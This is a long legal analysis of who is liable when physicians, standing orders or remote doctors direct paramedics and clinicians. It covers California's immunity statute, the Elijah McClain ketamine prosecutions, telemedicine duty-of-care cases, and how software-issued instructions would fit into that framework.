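Paramedics hold their own state licence or certificate. People in ambulance work often say that paramedics practise under the physician's licence, but Maggiore (2024), a lawyer and paramedic, lists this as a myth in *Legal Authority of EMS Medical Directors*. An employer assigns paramedics' shifts, pays them and can dismiss them. The medical director oversees their medical work and usually cannot hire or fire anyone. StatPearls' *EMS Medical Director Legal Issues and Liability* describes the director's relationship with paramedics in most states as supervision, not agency, which is what makes an employer answer for its staff.

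Vicarious liability therefore usually falls on the ambulance service. Weaver found no appellate court that had decided whether a physician who gives medical control is vicariously liable for a paramedic's negligence, and thought courts were unlikely to impose such liability. In the closest hospital case, *Adams v. Leidholt*, the Colorado Supreme Court held that a physician is not liable for a hospital employee's negligence merely because the physician instructed that employee. A patient's lawyer could try the borrowed-servant argument used against surgeons, but a physician on the phone has less control over the details of the work than a surgeon in the operating room.

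The medical director still answers for their own negligence. *Legal Issues for the EMS Physician 2026* (Jaeger, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario in which a paramedic has twice put a breathing tube into a patient's oesophagus without noticing. The director asks a training officer to deal with it, keeps no record and never checks that the training took place. A third patient dies, and the family sues the director for negligent supervision.

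Directors also have considerable power over a paramedic's career. In a 1990 Minnesota case that Maggiore describes, an arbitrator reinstated a paramedic whom the medical director refused to supervise. An appeal court overturned the reinstatement because it would have forced the director to supervise someone the director believed should not be working. In Pennsylvania, a director withdrew paramedic Jeremy Fox's permission to practise after a trauma patient received a second dose of Versed without a live order. The director had interviewed the two paramedics who were training Fox, but not Fox. A state hearing officer later found too little evidence that Fox was incompetent, but by then Fox had lost the job over a skipped phone call. A careful director, by contrast, would rarely owe anything for a paramedic's mistake.

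Florida and Texas tie the medical director more closely to the crew's work. Florida's statute, which Maggiore presents as an outlier, requires the director to "supervise and assume direct responsibility for the medical performance" of EMTs and paramedics. A patient could argue that these words make a director liable for a paramedic's negligence even if the director was careful. A director would reply that they describe a duty to oversee, and that the legislature would have mentioned damages if it had meant to impose them. According to StatPearls, Texas uses delegated practice, in which the physician delegates particular skills to the crew. The old idea that crews work under a physician's licence is therefore more accurate there.

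### Why patients sue the crew and its employer

Weaver found that patients harmed before they reach hospital almost always sue the crew or, through vicarious liability, the crew's employer, rather than the physician who gave the orders. The crew touched the patient and wrote the record, and the employer has more money than a paramedic. To sue the physician for malpractice, the patient must also show a professional relationship with someone they never met. Weaver thought a live order would probably create one, because courts had already found one when a specialist advised another doctor by telephone.

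The physician can also argue that they reasonably relied on the crew. In *Perez v. Bay State Ambulance* (1992), EMTs in Massachusetts visited a sick 71-year-old man for the second time in a day and reported by radio that his condition had not changed much. The hospital physician offered to examine him again, but the family mainly wanted his prescription filled. The EMTs had him sign a release and left, and he died within hours. The state's highest court held that the physician had met accepted standards by relying on the radio report. The claim against the ambulance company could proceed as ordinary negligence.

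In *Johnson v. University of Chicago Hospitals* (1992), a federal appeal court reasoned that a hospital that takes on medical control of paramedics can be liable for directing them negligently. Chicago paramedics were about five blocks from the hospital with a one-month-old baby who had stopped breathing. The nurse directing them sent them to another hospital because the children's intensive care unit at hers was full. The second hospital had no such unit and transferred the baby to a third, where she died. A trial judge had dismissed the mother's negligence claim, but the appeal court revived it.

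Appeals courts have decided few cases like these, and immunity laws are one reason. By about 2001, at least 17 states had passed laws protecting physicians who provide medical control. Most required good faith and did not cover gross negligence, but some protected the physician however careless the order was. The New York judge in Artemiou's case called the physician's position a question of first impression. Several reported cases dealt with EMTs, paramedics and 911 operators, but not with the physicians who direct them.

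In 2026 Jaeger still told medical directors that they very rarely face liability, while lawsuits against crews had gone from unusual to frequent. Maggiore reported that claims against medical directors were rising too, partly because lawyers name everyone who appears in the patient's record. Both were teaching physicians about legal risk, and neither said how many judgments there had been.

### New York leaves the crew's employer in the case

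Artemiou's widow sued the City of New York, which employed the physician, and the hospital, which employed the paramedics. The judge dismissed the claim against the city because the physician was performing a government function as part of the 911 system. The New York Appellate Division upheld that decision in *Artemiou v City of New York* (2023). The physician worked for the fire department, acted only when paramedics on a 911 call asked her to, followed protocols set by an advisory committee, and could offer only what the paramedics could provide. The appeal judges did not consider whether the physician's order was careless.

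The claim against the hospital continued because the experts disagreed about whether the paramedics had neglected Artemiou's airway. A jury could make the hospital pay for what the paramedics did, but no court would decide whether the physician should have asked more questions.

When one crew directs another, the crew that obeys may also escape liability. In *DiMeo v Rotterdam Emergency Med. Servs., Inc* (New York Appellate Division, 2013), a town paramedic judged that Alessandro DiMeo, who had chest pain, was stable enough to travel to a more distant hospital, as his family had requested. DiMeo went with two EMTs from an ambulance company, without the paramedic. He got worse on the way, arrived in cardiac arrest and died the following week. The court held that the company was not liable for the paramedic's decisions because its EMTs had to defer to his medical judgement, and it found no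 proof that the EMTs had been careless themselves. The town was immune because its paramedic had been exercising discretion. DiMeo's widow could recover from neither, and the court never decided whether the paramedic's judgement had been reasonable.

An ambulance company in the same county tried to use that ruling in the New York Supreme Court's *Scott v City of Schenectady* (2025). Fire department paramedics had taken charge of a man who later died in hospital, and the company argued that its EMTs had only followed their instructions. The judge refused to dismiss the claim because the company had not shown that its EMTs were "completely subject to the control" of the paramedics and had no independent judgement. One EMT had testified that "generally speaking, you do what they tell you", unless it was illegal. That was not enough, because the state's protocols left crews room to adapt and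 the evidence did not establish who had decided on each step.

### California's section 1799.104, clause by clause

California addresses both the physician who gives instructions by radio and the ambulance crew that receives them in one short law, section 1799.104 of the Health and Safety Code, which the legislature added in 1980. The text is the same in Justia's *2016 California Code, Health and Safety Code, Section 1799.104* (2016) and FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, which lists it as current on 1 January 2025. Counsel Stack's *California § 1799.104*, a 2026 edition, still lists only the 1980 act.

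Subdivision (a) protects a "physician or nurse", so it covers the nurses who direct crews from some base hospitals. It does not mention the hospital or any company. The physician or nurse must act "in good faith", which requires honesty but not care, so a physician who honestly gives a careless order is protected. Unlike most of the laws Weaver described, the subdivision has no exception for gross negligence.

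The protection covers "emergency instructions" to a paramedic "at the scene of an emergency". Those last words could describe where the paramedic is or where the physician is. The San Francisco draft and a County of San Diego policy both cite the section, among others, as protection for physicians who happen to be at the scene and help without pay. It makes more sense to read the words as describing where the paramedic is, which would also protect the physician on the radio. Paramedics ordinarily take instructions from base-hospital physicians, so a law about instructions that left those physicians out would be odd. In the same division of the code, *Health and Safety Code Sections 1797.50-1797.97* also provides for base stations run by physicians who "issue advice and instructions" to crews.

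Subdivision (a) excludes only "civil damages as a result of issuing the instructions", so a licensing board can still discipline the physician. A patient can also argue that the harm came from something else, such as poor training or an unanswered call. A protocol that a medical director approved months earlier is hard to describe as an emergency instruction.

Subdivision (b) protects an "EMT-II or mobile intensive care paramedic" who follows the instructions of a physician or nurse. Those are old job titles, and *Health and Safety Code Sections 1797-1797.9* includes a rule for reading outdated titles as the modern ones. Subdivision (b) does not list basic EMTs, whom the code calls EMT-I. The paramedic must be working within the scope of their duties and follow the instruction "in good faith and in a nonnegligent manner".

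The physician therefore needs only good faith, while the paramedic needs good faith and reasonable care. Someone who has taken reasonable care is not negligent, so subdivision (b) gives paramedics little new protection. It mainly confirms that carrying out a physician's order is not a fault in itself. Their licences also remain at risk, since the state's EMS Authority investigates and disciplines paramedics, according to the California EMS Authority's *EMSA Statute Book 2022* (2022).

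If Artemiou had collapsed in Los Angeles, the physician who approved the Versed would probably have been immune, even if she should have asked about his oxygen level. The paramedics would not have been immune from the claim that they neglected his airway, because that claim doesn't depend on whether they followed an order. New York reached a similar result on different legal grounds, but the physician's immunity there depended on working for the city, while California's law also covers physicians at private hospitals.

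### What immunity does to a million-dollar claim

Suppose a patient has $1,000,000 in damages and a jury finds the physician and the paramedic equally at fault. The paramedic's employer will normally pay the paramedic's share.

| Who is immune | Patient recovers under several liability | Patient recovers under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000,000, half from each side | $1,000,000, all from one side if the patient chooses |
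| The physician | $500,000, from the paramedic's side | $1,000,000, all from the paramedic's side |
| The paramedic | $500,000, from the physician | $1,000,000, all from the physician |
| Both | Nothing | Nothing |

Under several liability, the patient bears the cost of the physician's immunity. Under joint and several liability, the ambulance service bears that cost and probably cannot recover the extra $500,000, because the physician owes the patient nothing. The table applies only where the jury may assign a share of the fault to someone who is immune, and states differ on that. Where the jury may not, the paramedic's side could owe the whole amount even under several liability.

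California mixes the two rules. Since voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, defendants have been jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for non-economic losses, such as pain. If $600,000 of the damages are economic and $400,000 are non-economic, and the court counts the immune physician's share, the paramedic's side owes the full $600,000 plus half of the $400,000, or $800,000 in total. The patient cannot recover the remaining $200,000.

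Under several liability, the ambulance service gains by blaming the immune physician, who may not be in court to reply. The patient's lawyer then has to argue that the paramedic should have known better than to follow the order, and make the paramedic look as careless as possible.

### Software on the line

Emergency services already use AI, though mostly for listening and paperwork. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42 per cent of 911 centres were using, testing or evaluating it in December 2026. The 740 emergency communications workers who responded wanted it to start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. In columns on EMS1, a news site for ambulance staff, Marcos (2026, *Beyond data entry*) wants AI to take over dispatchers' typing so that they can listen to callers, and Cebollero (2026, *Meet your new partner*) wants AI agents to handle routine administration for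 crews.

Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). Lawrence (2026), in *From smart glasses to smart policies*, warns of "shadow AI", meaning tools used at an ambulance agency without its knowledge.

None of these systems replaces the physician who approves a sedative. If one did, California's section 1799.104 would protect neither the software company nor a paramedic who followed the software. Subdivision (a) protects only physicians and nurses, and subdivision (b) protects paramedics only when they follow a physician's or nurse's instructions. The paramedic would lose little in law, because they could still defend themselves by showing reasonable care. In practice, they could no longer point to a licensed professional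 who had heard the facts and approved the step.

In the million-dollar example, the patient might recover more from a company than from an immune physician, because a company that was half at fault would owe $500,000 and the physician would owe nothing. But if the patient couldn't prove a case against the company, the jury might put all the fault on the paramedic, who would become the moral crumple zone.

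The result could be different under New York's rules, because a city that ran the software itself could argue that it was performing a government function, just as its physician was. The software would also be part of the 911 system, respond to paramedics' requests and work within approved protocols. But in DiMeo's case, the town was immune because its paramedic had used discretion, which the court contrasted with applying a rule that dictates the result. A city that required its paramedics to follow the software's instructions in every case would weaken its own claim that they were using discretion. The patient would still have to show that the city owed them a special duty, beyond its duty to the public.

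Software could improve the call by asking for the oxygen level every time before recommending a sedative, and its log would show whether the paramedic had answered. But like the physician, it would depend on the paramedic's description, and a paramedic struggling with a violent patient might be unable to give the reading. Someone would have to decide in advance whether the program should then refuse to recommend the drug, and a court could examine that decision. Nobody at the agency has made that decision or tested the tool when a paramedic uses shadow AI, such as a chatbot on their own phone. That paramedic would have neither a physician's order nor an approved protocol to point to.

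An agency could make section 1799.104 apply again by having a physician approve each recommendation, because the instruction would then come from a physician. The patient's protection would depend on how long the physician spent on each one. In a year, the Massachusetts physicians spent 26.6 hours on recorded calls, for services that handled more than 120,000 responses. Three minutes on every response would take about 6,000 hours, roughly the working year of three full-time physicians. Ten seconds each would take about 330 hours, and the physician's good faith would satisfy the statute either way.

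## The paramedics convicted after Elijah McClain's death

In August 2019, two paramedics in Aurora, Colorado, sedated Elijah McClain while police held him on the ground. They relied on a standing order and had no physician on the line. McClain died, and a jury convicted both paramedics of homicide.

Elijah McClain was 23. According to the Colorado Court of Appeals' *People v. Cooper* (2026), he was walking home from buying iced tea at a convenience store when three police officers tried to restrain him. He wore a black ski mask, and a 911 caller had reported that he looked "sketchy" and was moving his arms. One officer put him in a carotid hold, which cuts off blood to the brain, and he briefly lost consciousness. When he came to, he told the officers he couldn't breathe, and later he vomited. The Colorado Sun (2021) reported that he said during the restraint, "I'm an introvert. I'm just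 different."

An officer called for paramedics because McClain had passed out. Jeremy Cooper, the medic in charge of the call, arrived with his supervisor, Lieutenant Peter Cichuniec. Officers told them that McClain was "definitely on something" and had shown incredible strength. The two paramedics decided that he had excited delirium, a supposed condition of extreme agitation that their training covered. The Colorado State Grand Jury (2021) alleged that they reached this diagnosis after about two minutes, without speaking to McClain, touching him or taking his vital signs.

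The paramedics chose ketamine, a fast-acting general anaesthetic. A private ambulance company, Falck, carried the drug for the fire department and had trained both men in its effects. When its ambulance arrived, Cichuniec told a medic to draw up 500 mg. Cooper checked the syringe and injected McClain in the shoulder while officers held him. By the time they moved him to the stretcher, he was limp, with vomit coming from his nose and mouth. In the ambulance, the paramedics found he had no pulse. Doctors declared him brain dead three days after the injection.

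The county coroner's office listed the cause of death as undetermined. A forensic pathologist who later reviewed the evidence for the state attorney general concluded that McClain died of complications from ketamine given during a violent restraint.

### The dose

The medical director's standing order set the dose at 5 mg of ketamine per kilogram of body weight. McClain weighed 143 pounds, or 65 kg, so the order allowed 325 mg. He received 500 mg, or 7.7 mg per kilogram, which is 54 per cent more than the order allowed.

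The paramedics had to guess his weight, and the records contain three guesses.

| Weight | Dose at 5 mg per kg | What 500 mg amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 143 lb (65 kg), McClain's actual weight | 325 mg | 7.7 mg per kg |
| 187 lb (85 kg), Cichuniec's estimate | 425 mg | 5.9 mg per kg |
| 200 lb (90.7 kg), Cooper's estimate in the indictment | 453 mg | 5.5 mg per kg |
| 220 lb (100 kg), Cooper's estimate in the appeal judgment | 500 mg | 5.0 mg per kg |

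An estimate of 220 pounds for McClain's weight would explain the whole 175 mg excess. By Cichuniec's figures, his estimate accounts for only 100 mg, and he added the other 75 mg on purpose because he thought McClain was very agitated. That addition departed from the written rule, and witnesses disagreed about whether paramedics could adjust the dose in this way. Cichuniec accepted at trial that McClain had received over 50 per cent more than he should have.

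Even the correct dose would have been wrong if McClain did not need ketamine. Three physicians testified for the prosecution that they saw no medical reason to give it. One of them, a critical care specialist, said McClain already needed emergency treatment while he was on the ground.

### The charges and the verdicts

In 2019, the local district attorney declined to prosecute anyone. In June 2020, Governor Jared Polis ordered the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, to investigate, and a grand jury indicted three police officers and the two paramedics the following year. In *Statement of Attorney General Phil Weiser*, Weiser (2021) warned that the case would be difficult to prosecute.

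Each paramedic faced charges of reckless manslaughter, criminally negligent homicide and second-degree assault. Prosecutors told the jury that the two men had violated every step of their training and protocols, and that they had not examined McClain, properly estimated his weight or monitored him after the injection. One prosecutor said they had treated him "like he was a problem, not like he was their patient".

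Gruver and Brown (2026) report in *Homicide convictions reversed for Colorado paramedics who injected ketamine into Elijah McClain* that the paramedics argued in their defence that they had followed their training. They had been trained to recognise excited delirium and treat it with ketamine, and the police had described a man with abnormal strength. Both said they believed they were treating a patient.

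On 22 December 2023, the jury found both men guilty of criminally negligent homicide and acquitted them of manslaughter. It also found Cichuniec guilty of one count of second-degree assault, for giving a drug without consent and without a medical purpose. The jurors had been deadlocked that Friday afternoon, and the judge had told them to keep deliberating. One of them later swore that they had felt pressure to finish before Christmas, but the appeal court did not accept this as a reason for a new trial.

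The judge sentenced Cichuniec to five years in prison. In September 2024 a judge changed that sentence to four years' probation, Denver7 reports. Cooper received four years' probation and a 14-month jail term on work release, according to Courthouse News. Other juries convicted one of the police officers, Randy Roedema, and acquitted the other two.

The city of Aurora settled the McClain family's civil lawsuit for $15 million in 2021, before these verdicts. That year Colorado passed House Bill 21-1251, which restricts the use of ketamine outside hospitals and bars police from directing crews to give it.

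### Reaction among ambulance crews

Criminal charges against ambulance crews used to be very rare, but Jaeger told medical directors in 2026 that they had risen significantly. He said this was because prosecutors had become more willing to charge first responders after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and because cameras now record much of what crews do. In PBS's *Homicide convictions reversed for paramedics who injected Elijah McClain with ketamine*, the criminologist Alex Piquero predicts that crews will think of the case when they treat people in police custody.

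The American College of Emergency Physicians and the International Association of Fire Fighters, a union, filed briefs in both paramedics' appeals. The Emergency Nurses Association joined the brief in Cooper's appeal.

Not everyone in the field thought the protocol should have protected the crew. David Givot, a former paramedic who now defends ambulance workers in court, considers the prosecution unfair and hopes the state will drop it. But in EMS1's *The McClain convictions were reversed*, he also tells crews that protocols are not "magical legal force fields". He writes that the police may supply information, but the paramedic is responsible for the assessment and the treatment decision. He puts some responsibility on agencies too, which he thinks should train crews in judgement instead of telling them just to follow the protocol.

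### The appeal

The Colorado Court of Appeals reversed both homicide convictions on 4 June 2026 because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong standard of care. In Colorado, a person commits criminally negligent homicide by causing a death through a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take, while failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The deviation must be much worse than the ordinary negligence that leads to civil damages.

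Cooper's lawyers asked the judge to tell the jury to compare him with a reasonable paramedic in Aurora. The judge refused and used the standard wording, "a reasonable person". During deliberations, the jurors asked, "May we have a definition of the standard of care?" The judge told them to give the words their ordinary meaning.

The appeal judges held that the comparison should have been with a reasonable paramedic in Aurora in 2019, treating someone in McClain's condition. They relied partly on an earlier Colorado case about a former ski racer who had killed another skier, in which the court compared him with a trained racer.

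The judges found that the error could have hurt the paramedics, even though the law expects more skill from a professional than from a member of the public. An untrained person who came across McClain would probably have done nothing, so the jury could have treated any injection as a gross deviation.

Since McClain's death in 2019, the American Medical Association and other medical bodies have rejected excited delirium as a diagnosis. The court held that this does not count against the paramedics, because a jury must judge them by what their profession accepted in 2019. At a retrial, they could argue that a reasonable paramedic would have diagnosed excited delirium. The prosecution could still argue that a reasonable paramedic would first have taken McClain's pulse and spoken to him, as their training required.

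Weiser said he would appeal to the state's supreme court, which could delay any new trials (Peipert, Brown and Gruver, 2026, *What to know about new trials ordered for two paramedics*).

### The paramedic who gave no injection

Cichuniec argued that he could not have caused McClain's death because Cooper was the medic in charge and gave the injection, and that at most he had agreed with Cooper's assessment. The Colorado Court of Appeals rejected that argument in *People v. Cichuniec* (2026). Cichuniec was the senior officer present, he had agreed to the dose and told the medic to prepare it, and the jury could infer that he had the authority to overrule Cooper. This was enough for the jury to find that he had started the chain of events that led to the death.

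The judges also upheld Cichuniec's assault conviction, although the jury had acquitted Cooper of the same offence. Cooper alone had given the drug, so Cichuniec could be guilty only as a complicitor, meaning someone who intentionally helps or encourages another person's crime.

Colorado law has a defence for people who use reasonable force to give a recognised treatment in an emergency under a physician's direction. The judges said this might explain the two verdicts, because the jury may have decided that Cooper had committed the assault but that the prosecution had not disproved the defence in his case. Each man was entitled to the defence only for his own conduct. As a result, the paramedic who approved the injection still has a conviction, while the one who gave it has none unless he is convicted at a retrial.

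So a party that gives an instruction can be criminally liable. But Cichuniec had the same training as Cooper, was standing beside the patient, and had the same chance to examine him.

### The author of the standing order

The grand jury did not indict the medical director who issued the standing order. The prosecution used the order to show how far the paramedics had departed from it. Attacking the order as well would have supported the paramedics' claim that they had only done what they had been taught.

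A medical director would be hard to convict even if a crew had followed a bad order exactly. To convict the director as a complicitor, Colorado prosecutors would have to prove that the director intended to help with the criminal act and was aware of its circumstances. A physician who approved a protocol months earlier knows nothing about the patient. Prosecutors could instead charge the director with causing the death directly, as they did with Cichuniec. They would have to show that writing the order was a gross deviation from what reasonable medical directors did at the time, which would be very difficult if other services had similar orders.

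Changes in medical opinion protect the author of a standing order in the same way as the crew. If the order relies on a diagnosis that the profession later abandons, and a crew follows the order carefully, probably nobody has committed a crime. In a civil case, the medical director may also have the immunity that many states give physicians who direct crews.

### If software had estimated the weight

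Suppose Cooper had pointed a tablet at McClain, and an app approved by the fire department had estimated his weight at 220 pounds and displayed a dose of 500 mg. The dose would have been correct for that weight, and McClain would have received the same overdose. To blame Cooper for the dose, a prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable Aurora paramedic would have doubted the app. That might be possible, because the paramedics could have asked McClain what he weighed, and the police had told them that he spoke English, but it would be harder than showing that Cooper's own guess was careless.

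The rest of the case would hardly have changed. Using the app would not have excused the paramedics for failing to examine McClain or to watch his breathing after the injection. It also would not have rebutted the physicians' testimony that he should not have received ketamine at all.

A simpler app might have prevented part of the overdose. If Cichuniec had entered his own estimate of 187 pounds, a calculator using the standing order would have shown 425 mg. He would have had to override it to give 500 mg. If the app had recorded the override, prosecutors would have had clear evidence that he chose to exceed the order.

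### If software had named the diagnosis

An app that diagnosed excited delirium would raise a more serious problem, because the need for ketamine depended on that diagnosis. According to testimony, McClain was less agitated while the paramedics treated him than he had been while struggling with the officers. An app that accepted the officers' description would have repeated their mistake, and a paramedic might have trusted it more than he trusted the police. An app that required the paramedics to take the patient's pulse and talk to him before it suggested a diagnosis would have made them do the checks they skipped.

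The defence for people acting under a physician's direction might also fail because, like California's immunity for paramedics, it requires direction from a physician or nurse. A paramedic could argue that the medical director had approved the app, so its output was part of the director's instructions. The paramedic would still need to have reasonably believed that the treatment would help the patient.

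If software had confirmed the diagnosis and told a medic to prepare 500 mg, as Cichuniec did, Cooper would have been the only person at the scene whom prosecutors could charge over the ketamine. They could have looked for a defendant at the software company, but an engineer who had never heard of McClain could not have intended to help Cooper commit an assault. A homicide charge might have been possible if the company's own tests had shown that the app overestimated the weight of lighter people and managers had sold it anyway. Prosecutors would have had to find those tests and identify who had read them.

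The evidence against the paramedic would probably come from the company and the fire department. The company's manual might tell users to check every estimate against the patient. If the department's training repeated that warning, prosecutors could use it as they used the standing order, to show what the paramedic should have done. If the department had trained its crews to accept the estimates, the paramedic would have a much better defence, and the family would have a stronger civil claim against the city.

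## Remote doctors who advise the person at the bedside

The Aurora paramedics had no physician on the line. In telemedicine, a nurse or a doctor without the right specialty examines the patient and consults a physician somewhere else, who decides what to do or helps decide. If the patient is harmed, the remote physician can argue that the patient was someone else's, which a surgeon in the operating room can rarely do.

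A remote doctor who is sued can argue that they owed the patient no duty, which is the first element of negligence. A judge can accept this argument before any jury hears the case, ending the lawsuit against the doctor without anyone considering whether the advice was careful. Most American courts ask whether the doctor and the patient had a physician–patient relationship, meaning the doctor agreed, in words or by conduct, to take part in the patient's care. Speaking to the patient, reading the records or charging a fee is evidence of such a relationship. A doctor who gave an opinion over the phone may have done none of these things.

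Zacharias, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine*, surveyed court opinions across the 50 states. They classified seven states, including California and Georgia, as recognising a duty only if the doctor and patient had an express relationship. In another 22, including New York and Texas, courts may also infer a relationship from what the doctor did. Arizona, Colorado, Minnesota and Mississippi do not require a relationship for a duty to exist. Nearly all the other states had too little case law to classify.

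### Warren v. Dinter

Susan Warren, aged 54, went to the Essentia Health clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, on 8 August 2014 with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner, ordered tests, which showed a very high white blood cell count. Simon suspected an infection and thought Warren belonged in hospital, and had already written to Warren's employer to say so. Essentia had no hospital in Hibbing, so Simon called Fairview Range Medical Center, which assigned the call at random to Richard Dinter, one of three hospitalists on call. Hospitalists are physicians who care for inpatients, and at Fairview they decided whom to admit.

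The call lasted about ten minutes, and Simon and Dinter later disagreed about most of what was said. Simon said she described the symptoms and test results and asked for a bed, and that Dinter told her Warren didn't need one. Dinter said he heard only some of the results, and that when Simon asked whether Warren should be admitted, he replied, "to what end?" Both agreed that he attributed the results to diabetes and advised Simon to get it under control and see Warren again on Monday. Simon then asked Jan Baldwin, the physician she collaborated with at Essentia, who agreed that diabetes could explain the white cell count. Simon sent Warren home with medication for diabetes and pain. Three days later, Warren's son found her dead of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

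The son settled with Essentia and then sued Dinter and Fairview. The trial judge saw the call as an informal conversation between colleagues and dismissed the case, and a divided appeal court agreed. A majority of the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). It held that a physician owes a duty to someone who is not their patient if the physician acts in a professional capacity and can reasonably foresee that the person will rely on the physician's actions and be harmed if those actions fall below the standard of care.

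The court traced this test back a century. In 1919 it allowed a claim by parents who caught scarlet fever after a doctor wrongly told them that their daughter was no longer contagious. In 1980 it upheld damages against a lawyer who told a woman she had no case, although she had never formally become a client. In 2004 it held that doctors who failed to report that a girl had not been tested for a genetic disorder owed a duty to her mother, who later had another child with the disorder. In each case the adviser could foresee who would act on the advice and what harm would follow if it was wrong.

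Under this test, the question in Warren was whether Dinter should have expected Simon and her patient to rely on his answer. The majority thought a jury could find that he should have. Simon had no power to admit anyone to Fairview, and deciding on admissions was part of Dinter's job. She didn't know him and had called through the hospital's procedure, so the call did not look like a request for a favour from a colleague. The court limited its ruling to hospitalists who make admission decisions and left the status of informal consultations undecided.

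Two justices dissented. They pointed out that Dinter had never seen Warren or her records, and that Simon had told him Warren's examination was essentially normal. Simon could still have sent Warren to Fairview's emergency room, as Baldwin had once done when a hospitalist refused a patient. Simon had also testified that "two physicians" had changed her mind. The dissenters thought Dinter could not have foreseen that a trained professional would drop her own plan after one call. They also warned that the ruling would discourage good advice the most, because people are most likely to rely on good advice.

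The dissent's points about what Dinter knew are good, but they bear more on whether he was careless than on whether he owed Warren a duty of care. A jury could find that a reasonable hospitalist, given only what Simon told him, would have said the same. The majority also had a convincing answer on reliance. Both sides' medical experts described a standard of care for hospitalists handling such calls, and no patient could enforce that standard if the hospitalist owed no duty.

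The ruling left open whether Dinter was negligent. The experts still disagreed about whether he had met the standard of care and whether admission to a hospital would have saved Warren. An American Medical Association news article, Robeznieks's *More physicians being sued by patients they’ve never treated*, wrongly describes him as having been held liable. A month after the decision, the Star Tribune's *Minnesota Supreme Court ruling on malpractice causes stir in medical community* reported that the case would return to St. Louis County District Court for trial. Published accounts report no verdict and no settlement by Dinter or Fairview.

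### Texas and the doctor who says yes

In Texas, a physician must have a relationship with the patient to owe a duty, and being on call does not create that relationship. The courts look for some affirmative step towards treating the patient.

On 30 November 1984, an ambulance crew set out to take Barbara Wheeler, who was eight months pregnant and in labour, to a hospital in Galveston, about 90 miles away. They stopped at a small hospital on the way to check whether she could make the journey. A nurse there, Sylvia Colvin, found her cervix dilated to 4 cm and phoned Sergio Rodriguez, the general practitioner on call. By his account, Colvin wavered between 3 and 4 cm and settled on 3. Rodriguez offered to come in and examine Wheeler, Colvin said there was no problem, and he approved the transfer. The crew had doubts, partly because they understood that patients at 4 cm should not travel, but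 they went. The baby came on the way, buttocks first, and suffocated when the cervix closed around its neck.

In *Wheeler v. Yettie Kersting Memorial Hospital* (1993), the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas held that Dr. Rodriguez had formed a doctor-patient relationship with Wheeler, though he had never met or spoken to her, because he evaluated her condition and made a medical decision about it. An obstetrician testifying for the family listed ten things Rodriguez should have established before agreeing, including the frequency of the contractions, the baby's position and how Wheeler's earlier labours had gone. The court sent the claim back for trial.

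The judges distinguished two earlier Texas cases. In *Childs v. Weis* (1969), an on-call doctor told a nurse to have a woman in labour ring her own doctor. In *Fought v. Solce* (1991), an orthopaedic specialist twice refused to come in to see a man with a badly broken leg, which surgeons later amputated. The courts found that neither doctor owed the patient a duty. A Texas doctor who refuses to get involved is therefore safer from liability than one who tries to help, which gives on-call doctors a poor incentive.

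Two later decisions show how much depends on what the doctor says on the phone. In the Texas Court of Appeals' *Lection v. Dyll* (2001), an emergency physician described Sandra Lection's slurred speech and weakness to Louis Dyll, the neurologist on call. Dyll said it sounded like a type of migraine and she needed no further treatment. She had a disabling stroke the next morning. The court first ruled for Dyll but revived the case on rehearing. In 2002 another Texas panel ruled for an on-call physician who had also spoken to an emergency doctor by phone, because the on-call physician had made no medical decision about the patient, according to Horty Springer's *El Majzoub v. Appling*.

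Dinter might well have owed a duty in Texas too. By Simon's account, Dinter weighed the results, named a probable cause and decided against admission, which is close to what Rodriguez and Dyll did. The law is different in Georgia, where a 2018 decision cited by the Minnesota dissenters held that a hospitalist who discussed a patient with the treating doctors, and then refused to admit him, had no doctor-patient relationship with him.

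### Informal consultations

Doctors often ask each other for advice in corridors, by phone and by text message, which they call curbside consultation. The adviser usually relies on what the treating doctor reports, keeps no record and charges nothing. Most states protect the adviser from liability, on the theory that colleagues who feared lawsuits would stop answering. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, argues that Minnesota's foreseeability standard is so broad that it could end curbside consultations.

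Zacharias and colleagues found no evidence that it had. They also doubted that informal advice was good enough to deserve special protection. In a study they cite, which compared informal and formal consultations on the same patients, the information that passed between the doctors was inaccurate or incomplete about half the time, and the advice often changed after a formal consultation. They recommend Minnesota's rule until there is better evidence, though they concede that a review of the research found no link between greater malpractice liability and better care. The rule is therefore easier to justify as a way to compensate patients than as a way to prevent harm.

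Their main worry is a patient with a careless adviser and a careful treating doctor. In their example, a general paediatrician gives a neurologist all the facts and follows the neurologist's advice, but the neurologist has missed a danger that any competent neurologist would have spotted. The table shows whom the patient can sue successfully, assuming the patient can prove the rest of the case.

| Who was careless | Relationship required | Foreseeable harm is enough |
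|---|---|---|
| The adviser and the treating clinician | The treating clinician only | Both |
| The adviser only | Nobody | The adviser |
| The treating clinician only | The treating clinician | The treating clinician |

In the middle row, requiring a relationship leaves a complete responsibility gap, even though someone was plainly at fault.

### A stroke patient in the queue

When a remote doctor examines the patient by video, a doctor-patient relationship is hard to deny. The patient must still prove that the doctor's mistake caused the harm, which is difficult if the mistake was a delay.

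Donna Harvard had a stroke in Georgia in July 2014. The hospital contracted with a telemedicine company, Specialist on Call, to supply neurologists by video. The emergency physician wanted to know whether to give her tPA, a drug that dissolves clots. Doctors generally give it within three hours of the first symptoms, and no later than four and a half. The Court of Appeals of Georgia gives these time limits in *Harvard v. John D. Archbold Memorial Hospital, Inc* (2022).

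| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:00 a.m. | A friend notices that Harvard cannot speak |
| About noon | Her husband comes home and takes her to the emergency room |
| 1:07 p.m. | The emergency physician asks the company for a neurologist |
| About 1:50 p.m. | Scan and laboratory results arrive, and the physician passes them on |
| 2:56 p.m. | The company assigns a neurologist |
| 2:59 p.m. | The video consultation begins |
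| 3:17 p.m. | Hospital staff give tPA |

She received the drug 13 minutes before the longer limit ran out, then had a haemorrhage and died. A nurse at the company had ranked her case as intermediate because she seemed to be improving. When she got worse, the physician and a hospital nurse both followed up with the company. The contract required the neurologist to start within 30 minutes of being assigned, and the neurologist started within three. The delay that mattered was the 66 minutes between the results and the assignment, which that deadline did not cover.

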